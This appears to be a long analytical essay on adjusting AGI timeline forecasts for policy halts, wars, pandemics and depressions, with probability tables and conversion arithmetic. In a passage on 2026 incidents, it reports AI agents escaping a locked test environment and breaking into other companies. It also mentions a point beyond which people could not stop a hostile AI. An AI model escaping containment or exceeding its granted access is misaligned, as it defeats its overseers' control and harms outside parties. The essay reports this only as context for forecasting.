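Forecasters have published far less about a policy halt than about a war over Taiwan. Metaculus users answered *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), and Manifold traders bet on a copy of that question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, had a question about Anthropic alone, which 24/7 Wall St. covered in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Alexander and the panel in Oscar's post gave estimates for longer periods.

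| Forecasters and date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, February 2025 | An international pause on large training runs is in effect on 1 January 2028 | 5% |
| Manifold, February 2025 | OpenAI voluntarily pauses research on AI capabilities before 2027 | 16% |
| Manifold, May 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause on all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026 | 12% |
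| Metaculus, mid-2025 | The same announcement before 2026 | 2.5% |
| Metaculus, mid-2025 | Three or more leading AI companies jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026 | 10% |
| Polymarket, 10 October 2026 | Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October | 40% |
| Panel in Oscar's post, December 2026 | Deliberate pacing delays TED-AI | 19% |
| Alexander | The United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI passes the "point of no return" | 40% |

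The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of the same announcement differed by a factor of almost five. The 2.5% from 85 Metaculus users deserves more weight than Manifold's price, which comes from bets with play money. Both forecasts, like the other figures from 2025, predate the incidents and calls for a slowdown in 2026.

The question's rules also make it a poor guide to AGI dates. Manifold's copy specifies that "the length of the pause does not matter", so a one-day pause would count as much as a ten-year one. The Polymarket forecast has a similar limitation. Its traders considered a week's pause in training in October much more likely than Manifold's traders had considered an international pause, but a week's pause would have affected AGI far less than a treaty.

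The panel's 19% is the most useful figure for adjusting a short timeline, because it refers to a delay in a defined AI milestone. Oscar used it to shift the AI Futures Project's medians by seven to nine months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a higher figure for a longer period, a 30% chance that regulation would derail transformative AGI by 2043.

Alexander's 40% is the chance of a pause before people can no longer stop an AI that wants to eliminate them, not the chance of a pause before AGI. He gives an even chance that this point comes within ten years of AGI, so many of the pauses he has in mind could start after AGI arrives.

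Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Assuming no nuclear war and no international pause, he gives it a 50% chance by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Suppose half of his 40% chance of a pause falls before AGI, and such a pause adds at least 20 years. If a pause is equally likely whether AGI would otherwise come early or late, the unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That happens around 2039, so his median moves five years later. If only a quarter of the pause probability falls before AGI, his median moves about two and a half years later. Both shifts would be somewhat smaller because Alexander thinks pauses are more likely in futures where AGI takes longer.

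A list of about twenty AGI questions on Metaculus in October 2026 had none about a pause, moratorium or treaty, though it covered mind uploading, extreme poverty and who will build AGI first. It did include a question about government intervention to advance AGI, in which 91 users gave a median of February 2028 for the start of a project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes.

The policy condition is harder to weigh than the others because there are so few forecasts of it. Forecasters can check an estimate for a world war against the number of past wars, but no government has ever stopped AGI development. Forecasters also need to know when a halt would start and how long it would last, and only Oscar's panel estimated the length of the delay to a particular milestone.

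### The case that a halt is likely

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Berkowitz reports that before the midterm elections, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with the threat of AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Democrats won both houses and will take control in January. Voters who dislike the pace of AI may still care more about other issues, so the poll is better evidence that a halt would be popular than that Congress will pass one.

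Governments can respond faster to incidents than to polls. Axios reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws undetected for nearly two decades. The disclosure pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, but neither event led to a moratorium.

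A frightening enough event might lead governments or companies to halt AI development. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, there will be a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the 11 September 2001 attacks or the arrival of Covid-19. Participants in an earlier forecasting workshop, described in *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, also imagined a catastrophe that led to a lasting pause.

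Company leaders have made restrictions more respectable by asking for them. On 12 September, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's call for slower development within nine hours of its publication. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' strongest internal models are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

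However, the leaders support a slower pace, not a moratorium. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### The case that it is not

Rivalry with China limits how much the United States can slow down alone. In September, Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". This argument is strong against a long national moratorium, but weaker against a delay of weeks or an agreement that includes China. The two governments have begun to cooperate, with the White House taking steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

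A full agreement is much less likely. Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today to seek one. He thinks the Trump administration is very unlikely to try. Even if the chance of it trying were one in three, the chance of an agreement would be only 5%.

Companies face a similar problem. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone loses customers and investors to the rest. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times attributes the difference partly to pressure from investors in the company, which had gone public that month. Amodei wants a law that applies to every developer because it would remove much of this problem.

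The White House shows little sign of supporting such a law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies use to keep out smaller competitors. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses building small custom models cannot. Lawmakers could partly answer this objection by exempting small developers, but some safety advocates consider customised small models dangerous too.

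Amodei's proposals also met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in Washington, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). A month earlier, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability. If officials stop listening to AI companies, the companies' support for regulation will have less influence.

Short timelines leave little time to overcome this resistance. If the AI Futures Project is right that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, the new Congress will have at most a year to pass a law before then. A president can act faster, as the June order suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models shows, but restricting access to a model doesn't stop its developer from building the next one.

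Companies have already chosen several delays of weeks or a few months, so more are likely. A halt lasting years is unlikely before 2030 unless a disaster creates political support for one. It is a more serious possibility for forecasts of AGI in the late 2030s, because by then the United States will have had several elections and there will have been more time for Alexander's warning shot to happen.

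### Why a policymaker may want the condition held fixed

A forecast that includes the chance of a halt can mislead the people who decide whether to impose one. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a halt and a 10% chance with one. If forecasters are 70% sure that Congress will impose a halt, their unconditional forecast is 25% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1). A senator who sees that figure may decide that a halt is not urgent. If enough senators decide this because of the forecast, and the chance of a halt falls to 20%, the unconditional forecast rises to 50%.

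The two conditional figures don't have this problem, because they stay valid whatever Congress decides. The senator can see what a halt would change by comparing the 60% chance of AGI without one to the 10% chance with one. For this comparison, the 60% has to be the chance of AGI if Congress chooses not to act, without treating that choice as evidence about AI progress. Inaction could be a sign that progress has been disappointing, and the 60% shouldn't be adjusted for that.

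A forecast should hold fixed only the decisions its reader can influence. An American senator can treat American law as a choice but still needs to forecast what China will do. The head of an AI company can hold the company's training schedule fixed and forecast what governments and competitors will do.

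## The combined probability of the conditions

To turn a technical forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster has to combine the risks of war, pandemic, depression and policy halts into a single number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most explicit attempt in a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and take it to mean systems that already work at scale by 2043, for under $25 an hour, with robot bodies where a job needs them. An AI as intelligent as a human but too expensive for most jobs would not count, so their milestone is harder to reach than most.

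"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and gives each a probability of success by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The technical steps are algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%), low running costs (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and enough chips and electricity (46%). Multiplying these gives 1.1%. The other five steps concern interruptions that could delay AGI past 2043.

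| Interruption | Chance that it does not derail AGI by 2043 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | A guess |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | A guess |
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war × 75% chance that it derails AGI |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% for natural pandemics × 95% for engineered ones |
| Depression | 95% | 10% chance of a depression × 50% chance that it derails AGI |

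The chance of avoiding all five is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38.

The remaining 62% is the chance that at least one interruption derails AGI that would otherwise have arrived in time. Including this risk lowers Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast from 1.1% to 0.4%.

### Where the five figures come from

The figures for regulation and AI-caused delay have the least support. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that societies have held back other technologies, such as nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. They expect pressure for regulation to grow as AI threatens jobs and national security. But these precedents don't yield a probability, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they are guessing.

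They use "AI-caused delay" to mean that early AGI systems, still too expensive to transform the economy, might advise people to slow down or might slow progress themselves. Because this could happen only after some form of AGI exists, a forecast of the first AGI, rather than of cheap AGI in wide use, should leave this factor out. Doing so lowers the 62% to 58%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected forecasts of war made between 2021 and 2023. One group of superforecasters gave a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years, which becomes 36% over fifteen years at a constant rate. The highest figure, 71% over fifteen years, is much less reliable because it was calculated by using the share of international relations experts who predicted a Chinese attack within a year, about 8% in polls, as the probability of an attack.

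Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower forecasts, perhaps 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. Depending on how much these overlap, the chance of at least one is between 30% and 40%. They settled on 40% because they expect progress towards AGI to make war more likely. A country that saw a rival about to build AGI might fear for its exports and its military standing, and attack while it still could. They describe this adjustment as substantial, but it adds ten percentage points at most.

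Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 75% chance that a severe war derails AGI is reasonable if the delay is long and developers can only just reach the milestone in time. The earlier estimate for Taiwan was much lower. In it, an invasion delays AGI by three years after a year's lag, which pushed AGI past a twenty-year date only 13% of the time because the calculation spread AGI's arrival evenly over the twenty years. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come in the last five years. If its arrival is spread over those five years instead, the same invasion derails it 53% of the time. A four-year delay would raise this to 68%, and a five-year delay to 83%.

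Their estimate for engineered pandemics is harder to defend. They give perhaps a 3% chance that one kills about 1% of humanity within twenty years, but a 5% chance that one derails AGI. The second figure can exceed the first only if AI progress makes such attacks considerably more likely, or if smaller ones can also derail AGI. They argue that AI will make pathogens easier to design, but they reached the 5% by choosing a middle value from several rough ranges.

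### Applying the 62% to other forecasts

Because the five factors multiply the technical forecast, they lower a high forecast by far more points than a low one. They lower Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 1.1% by 0.7 points, but would lower a 50% forecast for 2043 by 31 points, to 19%. On these figures, someone who gives AGI an even chance by 2043 on technical grounds would have to think it unlikely once the five factors are included.

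But a forecaster who starts at 50% probably thinks AGI could arrive well before the twenty years are up. If the possible arrival dates are spread evenly over that period, a 40% chance of war lowers the forecast by about 5% of its value with a three-year delay, or 8% with a five-year delay, rather than 30%. Changing the reduction for war alone from 30% to 5% raises the adjusted forecast from 19% to 26%. The reductions for pandemics and depressions would shrink for the same reason. The reduction for regulation might not, because a ban could last for decades.

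The 62% also depends on the length of the forecast. As an illustration, suppose the risk is the same every year. The annual rate *h* then has to satisfy

(1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.377,

which gives about 4.8% a year.

| Years until the date | Chance of derailment at 4.8% a year | A 50% technical forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 39% |
| 10 | 39% | 31% |
| 20 | 62% | 19% |

The essay counts from 2023. Nothing has derailed AGI since then, and about 16 years remain, so at the same rate the figure for 2043 would now be 54%.

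Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not calculate these shorter-term figures. They advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to "substantially reduce" their estimates of derailment, because an interruption matters only if it happens well before AGI arrives. The constant rate already lowers these estimates somewhat, but probably not enough, because it still relies on factors chosen for a milestone near the end of the forecast window, whereas someone who expects AGI in 2028 and is forecasting for 2031 has three years to spare.

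A constant rate fails even more clearly over longer periods, since it would give a 98% chance of derailment by 2100. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast for 2100, the five chances of avoiding derailment rise to 90%, 95%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Together these give 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of derailment, less than half that in their forecast for 2043. Wars and depressions are more likely over 77 years than over 20, but even an interruption lasting decades would leave time to build AGI by 2100.

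The 62% therefore depends on both the chance of a disaster and how much time developers would have to recover before the date.

Samotsvety's conditional and unconditional forecasts from 2022 together implied a 10–13% chance that a catastrophe comes before AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factors for war, pandemics and depression, excluding those for regulation and AI-caused delay, give 16% by 2100. The two groups used different milestones and methods, but they roughly agree on the long-term risk of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for 2043 is much larger, mostly because they think developers will have little time to spare.

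### Overlapping causes

Multiplying the five figures is valid only if each is conditional on the previous interruptions not having derailed AGI. The 70% for war, for example, has to be the chance of avoiding a derailing war in worlds where regulation hasn't derailed AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders aimed to estimate such conditional probabilities, but they took the war figure from general forecasts that were not conditional on regulation. If derailing regulation and derailing war tend to occur in the same futures, multiplying the figures counts some of those futures twice.

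Without any assumption about how the five risks overlap, the total risk of derailment could be anywhere from 30% to 85%. It is 30% if the other four derailments happen only in futures that also have a derailing war, and 85% (the sum of the five risks) if no two happen together. A 50% technical forecast would become 35% in the first case and 7.5% in the second.

Some of these risks probably overlap. A warning from an AI system would probably slow progress by persuading governments to regulate, so AI-caused delay and regulation may be largely the same risk. War and regulation could also occur together if governments at war took control of AI companies, or if a war over AI ended in a treaty restricting it. Depressions probably overlap less with the other risks, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their rate on the depression of the 1930s, which began in peacetime.

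Suppose that all AI-caused delay works through regulation, and that half the futures with derailing regulation also have a derailing war. The chance of avoiding both war and regulation is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 55%. Including pandemics and depressions reduces this to 47%, so the chance of at least one derailing event is 53% instead of 62%. Even with this much overlap, a 50% conditional forecast becomes an unconditional forecast of only 24%, compared with 19% without the overlap.

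Multiplication can also make the total too low, because it compares each interruption with the deadline separately. A one-year pause in training might leave AGI on time, and so might a one-year chip shortage, but the two together could make it late, and none of the five factors covers that case.

### Risks that depend on AI progress

For adjusting a technical forecast, the relevant risk is the one in futures where AGI is on course to arrive in time:

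P(AGI by the date) = P(on course) × P(no derailment, given on course).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this formula. They expect regulation, war and engineered pandemics to be more likely than average in those futures. If war is more common when AI progresses quickly, as in the earlier example of the fast and slow worlds, a forecaster who used the average risk of war instead would adjust too little.

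The estimate for depressions is less careful. It uses the historical rate of 0.5% a year, although an economy in which AI already does much of the work might be growing too fast for an ordinary depression. Such an economy could also be more fragile if its growth depended on an AI investment boom that later collapsed. Since depressions contribute only 5%, neither possibility changes the total much.

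The formula also leaves out disruptions that could speed up AI, such as a war that increases military spending. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a separate factor for the harm from war but none for this possible benefit. The omission matters most for forecasters who expect AGI slightly after the deadline, because a small acceleration would bring it forward enough to meet the deadline in many of the futures they consider.

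### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics said the essay's argument was an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone who divides an outcome into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss a well-known example from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to have a better than even chance in the sixth.

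Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that a product of ten uncertain factors will almost always be small, but reply that theirs is small for good reasons. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI. They also adjusted their estimates to fit a world where the earlier steps had succeeded, for example by assuming that companies would build chip factories far faster than they do today. As a test, they applied the same framework to 2100 and got a 41% chance of transformative AGI.

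That test shows that the framework can produce a high probability, but it doesn't confirm the estimates for 2043, because small errors in each factor matter less when most of the factors are close to 100%.

The objection is weaker against the interruptions than against the technical steps. Unusually good progress in one technical area may make up for a shortfall in another, as better algorithms can for slower chips. Interruptions such as a long war and a ban on training don't offset each other. The war and depression factors also explicitly allow for AGI arriving despite these events, so the calculation doesn't require peace.

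But the objection does apply to how people choose the numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they find it hard to be more than 80% confident about war, or close to 100% confident about pandemics. Nobody can estimate the chance of AI regulation by 2043 to within five points, and if caution made each of their five figures five points too low, the chance of avoiding all five events would be 51% instead of 38%.

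Dividing a risk into parts can have a similar effect. They considered natural and engineered pandemics separately and gave each a 5% chance of derailing AGI. Support theory predicts that they would have given a lower total for pandemics as a single risk, but it doesn't establish which total is more accurate.

### Interruptions already in the trend

Another objection is that past trends already reflect past interruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for chip production uses Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which grew about 50% a year over five and a half years. That period included Covid-19 and a global chip shortage. A forecaster who extended the trend and then lowered the forecast to allow for another pandemic would count the same kind of delay twice.

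This is a good reason not to adjust for minor disruptions, but it doesn't apply to the events behind most of the 62%. The Nvidia data cover a period with no world war, no depression and no pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918. A once-a-century event has only about a 5% chance of occurring in any period of five and a half years. A trend measured over such a short and fairly lucky period is likely to be too steep as a forecast for the actual world. No AI trend includes a long policy halt either, because there has never been one.

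A forecaster can avoid counting shocks twice by adjusting only for events worse than any in the data. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly do this, since they consider severe wars, severe pandemics and depressions rather than every shock that might slow AI for a few months.

### Why forecasters' adjustments don't measure catastrophe

Looking at how much forecasters adjust their own models would be simpler than this arithmetic. Several have published both a model's median and an all-things-considered median. If the model left out wars and bans, the gap between the two medians might seem to show how much weight the forecasters give those events.

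| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Model's median | All-things-considered median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2028 |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |

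The model medians for April 2025 come from the more complex of Lifland and Jurkovic's two published models. The simpler one had a median of 2027 for both of them, so the size of the gap for Lifland depends on which model is used.

Lifland and Jurkovic named geopolitics among the influences. But when Lifland explained his own adjustment in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 account of its changing forecasts, he cited the chance that the model rested on confused reasoning, used a poor framework or left out important factors. He also gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb, most of which pointed to later dates. The missing factors could include war, but he didn't single it out.

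The model's later history supports his explanation. In May 2025 he revised it in response to criticism, and its median moved from 2028 to 2030, the same as his all-things-considered median in April. The corrections closed the gap without any change in the risk of war.

Jurkovic's range is also hard to reconcile with a large allowance for catastrophe. The complex model gave him a 10% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive after 2044, but in his all-things-considered forecast that date was earlier, 2040. Adding wars and depressions to a model that lacks them should make very late dates more likely. He may mainly have been blending the complex model with the simpler one, which had put the equivalent date at 2033.

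Lifland's adjustment in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post was mainly for model error and data limits. It also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. A catastrophe could explain such a late date, but so could a technical obstacle that takes decades to overcome.

Lifland's post refers readers to a supplement that lists every adjustment he considered. Readers can't determine from the list how much weight the group gave to interruptions, because the group's members had not all made the same assumption about slowdowns. The group edited its supplementary materials in August 2026 to match its new condition.

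With that change, the forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns by definition, so the earlier gaps should have disappeared if they had mainly reflected government action. But in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland still adjusted the model's dates for coding, and his top reasons were again model error and data.

His colleague Brendan Halstead also lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He thought the model was too confident, for reasons including rough input data, possible bottlenecks in the reliability of AI systems, and unknown unknowns. Someone who attributed the reduction to catastrophes would wrongly infer a 14% chance that one prevents the milestone from being reached by 2030 (1 − 60/70).

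An adjustment can also combine changes in opposite directions. Lifland's January 2026 median for AI that surpasses top experts was a year and a half earlier than his model's. He could have added a year for possible wars and subtracted two and a half for the kinds of automation that the model left out. The published gap would be the same if he had ignored war and subtracted only a year and a half for automation.

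Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast left a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. If the forecast was for the actual world, he must have put the chance of a catastrophe that prevents AGI until then at no more than about 6%, since that figure also covers every technical reason for failure. The limit does not apply to catastrophes that cause shorter delays, such as a war that pushes AGI from 2030 to 2035.

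The gap between a model's output and a forecaster's judgment can be far too large for any plausible risk of catastrophe to explain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates when developers will have enough compute for transformative AI. Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs are not the authors' all-things-considered views. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs this model with inputs from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and compares the results with the participants' own forecasts.

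The model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but they answered 3.75% when asked directly in the follow-up survey. With the experts' inputs it gives 65%, but they answered 16%. For catastrophe to explain these gaps, it would have to prevent transformative AI in 93% of the cases where the superforecasters' inputs imply it would arrive by 2070, and in 75% of those cases for the experts. But the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 9%. They must have doubted that having the required compute would be sufficient for transformative AI, or have given inputs that didn't match their overall views.

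Measuring how much possible interruptions change an AGI forecast requires two forecasts that differ only in whether they assume there will be none. Samotsvety's two forecasts from 2022 come closest, but they used slightly different milestones.

### A range for short and long horizons

The forecasters' adjustments can't be used to find the combined probability, so it has to be estimated from the separate risks. If the risks are independent, the earlier estimates for great-power war, a war over Taiwan, pandemics and depressions combine to about 8–14% for a date five years away. Since the two war estimates overlap, 5–12% is more reasonable. The same steps give about 5–15% for a date twenty years away.

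Policy halts are harder to estimate. For the near term, the panel in Oscar's post gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing delays AI that surpasses top experts. If AGI's arrival is spread evenly over five years, a one-year delay would push it past the date in a fifth of those cases, and a three-year delay in three fifths. Multiplying these fractions by 19% gives a risk from policy halts of about 4–11%.

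For a twenty-year date, 10% is a reasonable lower figure for the chance that regulation derails AGI. It assumes that a quarter of Scott Alexander's 40% chance of an international pause is for a pause before AGI, and that such a pause lasts long enough to derail it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% for regulation can serve as the upper figure.

| | Five-year date | Twenty-year date |
|---|---|---|
| War, pandemic and depression | 5–12% | 5–15% |
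| Policy halts | 4–11% | 10–30% |
| Combined chance of derailment | About 10–20% | About 15–40% |
| A 50% technical forecast becomes | 40–45% | 30–43% |

The combined row treats policy halts as independent of the other risks. The five-year range lies mostly below the 22% from the constant-rate illustration, which is consistent with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's advice to readers with short timelines. Most of the extra risk over twenty years comes from policy halts, because a distant date leaves more time to recover from a temporary war or depression but not from a lasting ban.

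These ranges suit a forecaster who spreads the probability of AGI's arrival fairly evenly over the period. A forecaster who thinks AGI could only just arrive by 2043 should use a higher figure. With the overlap assumed earlier, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates combine to about 53%. That is defensible for the second forecaster but far too high for someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s.

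## Comparing forecasts that rest on different conditions

Readers usually see AGI forecasts side by side in a table or chart. If one forecast assumes no wars or bans and another allows for them, part of the gap between their dates comes from that difference rather than from disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

### Two published comparisons

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues compare three kinds of forecast. The 2023 survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047. Metaculus users gave a median of about 2033 in early 2026. Researchers who put newer data into the older compute-centric models get dates around 2030.

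The review's summary and its chapter on forecasting methods give the 2047 date without mentioning that survey respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science. The chapter lists several weaknesses of expert surveys, including optimistic samples, sensitivity to wording and a tendency to place AGI 15–25 years away regardless of when the survey is done, but it doesn't list this condition. It also doesn't mention that Metaculus users have to allow for wars and bans.

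Sarma and colleagues explicitly assume that current trends in investment and scaling will largely persist. They name tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation among the things that could end those trends. The Metaculus forecast in the review doesn't share this assumption.

The AI Futures Project made a similar comparison when it announced its new model in December 2025. It gave the survey's median as 2047 or 2116, "depending on the definition", alongside a median of 2030 from an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold questions. It gave the two definitions in a footnote, but did not mention in either place that respondents were told to assume no disruption only in the question that produced the 2047 date.

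The omission doesn't undermine the RAND review's main finding that forecasts have moved earlier. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year, and the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033. The survey used the same condition in both years, and Metaculus used none at either time, so a difference in conditions can't explain either shift. The difference does matter when comparing a survey date with a Metaculus date, because only the survey date is conditional.

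### Which way each error runs

Interruptions mostly delay AGI, so removing a no-catastrophe condition moves a forecast later. This widens the gap with another forecast if the adjusted one was already the later of the two. If it was the earlier one, the gap narrows or the order reverses.

The updated compute-centric models give a date about three years before the Metaculus median of 2033. Allowing for interruptions moves their date later, towards 2033, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from the models' assumption of no interruptions rather than from different views about AI. A long enough expected delay would move their date past 2033. Epoch AI's GATE model already gives a later date, 2034, so removing the same assumption widens its gap with Metaculus.

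The survey date is already 14 years later than the Metaculus date, and the same correction moves it even later. The correction therefore shrinks the disagreement between the models and Metaculus but enlarges the one between Metaculus and the survey. Hidden conditions don't explain why AI researchers give such late dates, because the researchers would have given later dates if they had allowed for wars and depressions.

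### Converting a conditional forecast

A rough conversion takes four steps.

1. **Identify what the forecast leaves out.** The survey excludes major disruptions to science, but some respondents may have thought that a ban on large training runs didn't count as one, and allowed for it. The AI Futures Project's November forecast excludes only substantial deliberate slowdowns. An all-things-considered forecast may already include some interruptions, and a conversion would then count them twice.
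2. **Choose a hazard rate and an average delay.** For great-power war, an invasion of Taiwan, pandemics and depressions, the low ends of the earlier five-year estimates add up to about 5% a year and the high ends to about 9%. The average delay is about three years in both cases. One more percentage point a year for policy halts gives 6% and 10%. The lower setting below keeps the three-year delay, and the higher one uses four years because some halts could last more than a decade.
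3. **Turn the forecast into a yearly chance of AGI while work continues.** For the survey, a constant rate of 2.9% a year puts the median 24 years away, in 2047. It also gives a 10% chance by 2027, which matches the other date that Grace and colleagues published. A median four years away, like that of a model pointing to 2030, needs a rate of about 17% a year.
4. **Follow the possible futures year by year.** Let *W* be the share of futures where work continues and AGI hasn't arrived, and *S* the share where an interruption has stopped the work. Let *a* be the yearly chance of AGI, *h* the hazard rate of interruptions and *D* the average delay. Then, each year,

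futures that reach AGI = *a* × *W*

next *W* = *W* − *a* × *W* − *h* × *W* + *S*/*D*

next *S* = *S* + *h* × *W* − *S*/*D*

With the survey's rate and the lower setting, 2.9% of futures reach AGI in the first year and work stops in another 6%, so it continues in 91.1%. Another 2.6% of all futures reach AGI in the second year, for a total of 5.5%. The total would be 5.7% if work never stopped.

A spreadsheet is enough for this calculation. The table treats *a* as constant and uses steps much shorter than a year, which matter for near dates. Each forecast starts from its own date: early 2026 for the model and autumn 2023 for the survey.

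| Forecast | Chance of AGI | Years to wait, no interruptions | 6% a year, 3-year delay | 10% a year, 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a 2030 median | 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | 50% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| | 90% | 13.3 | 16.2 | 19.9 |
| Survey with a 2047 median | 10% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| | 50% | 24.0 | 28.1 | 33.1 |
| | 90% | 79.7 | 94.7 | 113.1 |

The model's median moves five to ten months later, and the survey's moves four to nine years later, to 2051 or 2056. The early dates hardly change. The dates by which AGI is 90% likely move the most, by three to seven years for the model and 15 to 33 years for the survey, because a long wait leaves time for several interruptions.

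Over a long wait, a year's worth of progress takes on average 1 + *hD* calendar years, which is 1.18 with the lower setting and 1.4 with the higher one. Multiplying the wait by this factor works well for distant dates. With the lower setting, it turns the survey's 24 years into 28.3, close to the 28.1 in the table. It overstates the change in a near-term median (4.7 years instead of 4.4) because in most of those futures AGI arrives before anything interrupts the work.

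The table covers only temporary interruptions. A permanent one can mean that AGI never reaches a 90% chance of having arrived, however late the date. With the survey's rate, this happens if the yearly risk of a catastrophe that permanently ends AI research is 0.32%, because AGI then never arrives in 10% of futures. With the model's rate, the yearly risk would have to be about 1.9%. A model is also least reliable in the upper tail for technical reasons. The AI Futures Project suggests guessing that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far, and "wouldn't dream of" confidently extending its own trend for thirty years.

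How far interruptions move the median also depends on the shape of the forecast. If someone were certain that AGI would take exactly four years without interruptions, allowing for interruptions wouldn't move the median. The chance of four uninterrupted years is 79% with the lower setting and 67% with the higher one, so AGI would still arrive on time in more than half of futures.

One percentage point a year for policy halts may also be too low for short timelines. Oscar's calculation moved medians by seven to nine months to allow for deliberate pacing alone, and those medians were much less than four years away. If alarm about AI grows as AGI approaches, the hazard rate should rise over the forecast period instead of staying constant.

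With the converted dates, the disagreements in the RAND review look like this:

| Comparison | As published | With model and survey converted |
|---|---|---|
| Model and Metaculus | 3 years | 2.1–2.6 years |
| Metaculus and survey | 14 years | 18–23 years |
| Model and survey | 17 years | 21–25 years |

Alternatively, a reader can remove interruptions from the Metaculus forecast. If users had allowed for them at these rates, their median would move 10 to 18 months earlier, to late 2031 or 2032. The gap with the survey would then be about 15 years instead of 18–23. The forecasts stay in the same order, but interruptions add more years to long waits than to short ones, so an unconditional comparison makes the disagreement look larger. It is unknown whether Metaculus users allow for interruptions at anything like these rates.

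### Definitions matter more

Even the higher setting moves the survey median by only nine years, whereas asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. That gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023). Grace and colleagues call it surprising, because machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation or come close. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, which is also a bigger difference than either setting produces.

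Sarma and colleagues interpret the 69 years partly as a lag between capability and use, although the survey questions about both milestones concerned only feasibility.

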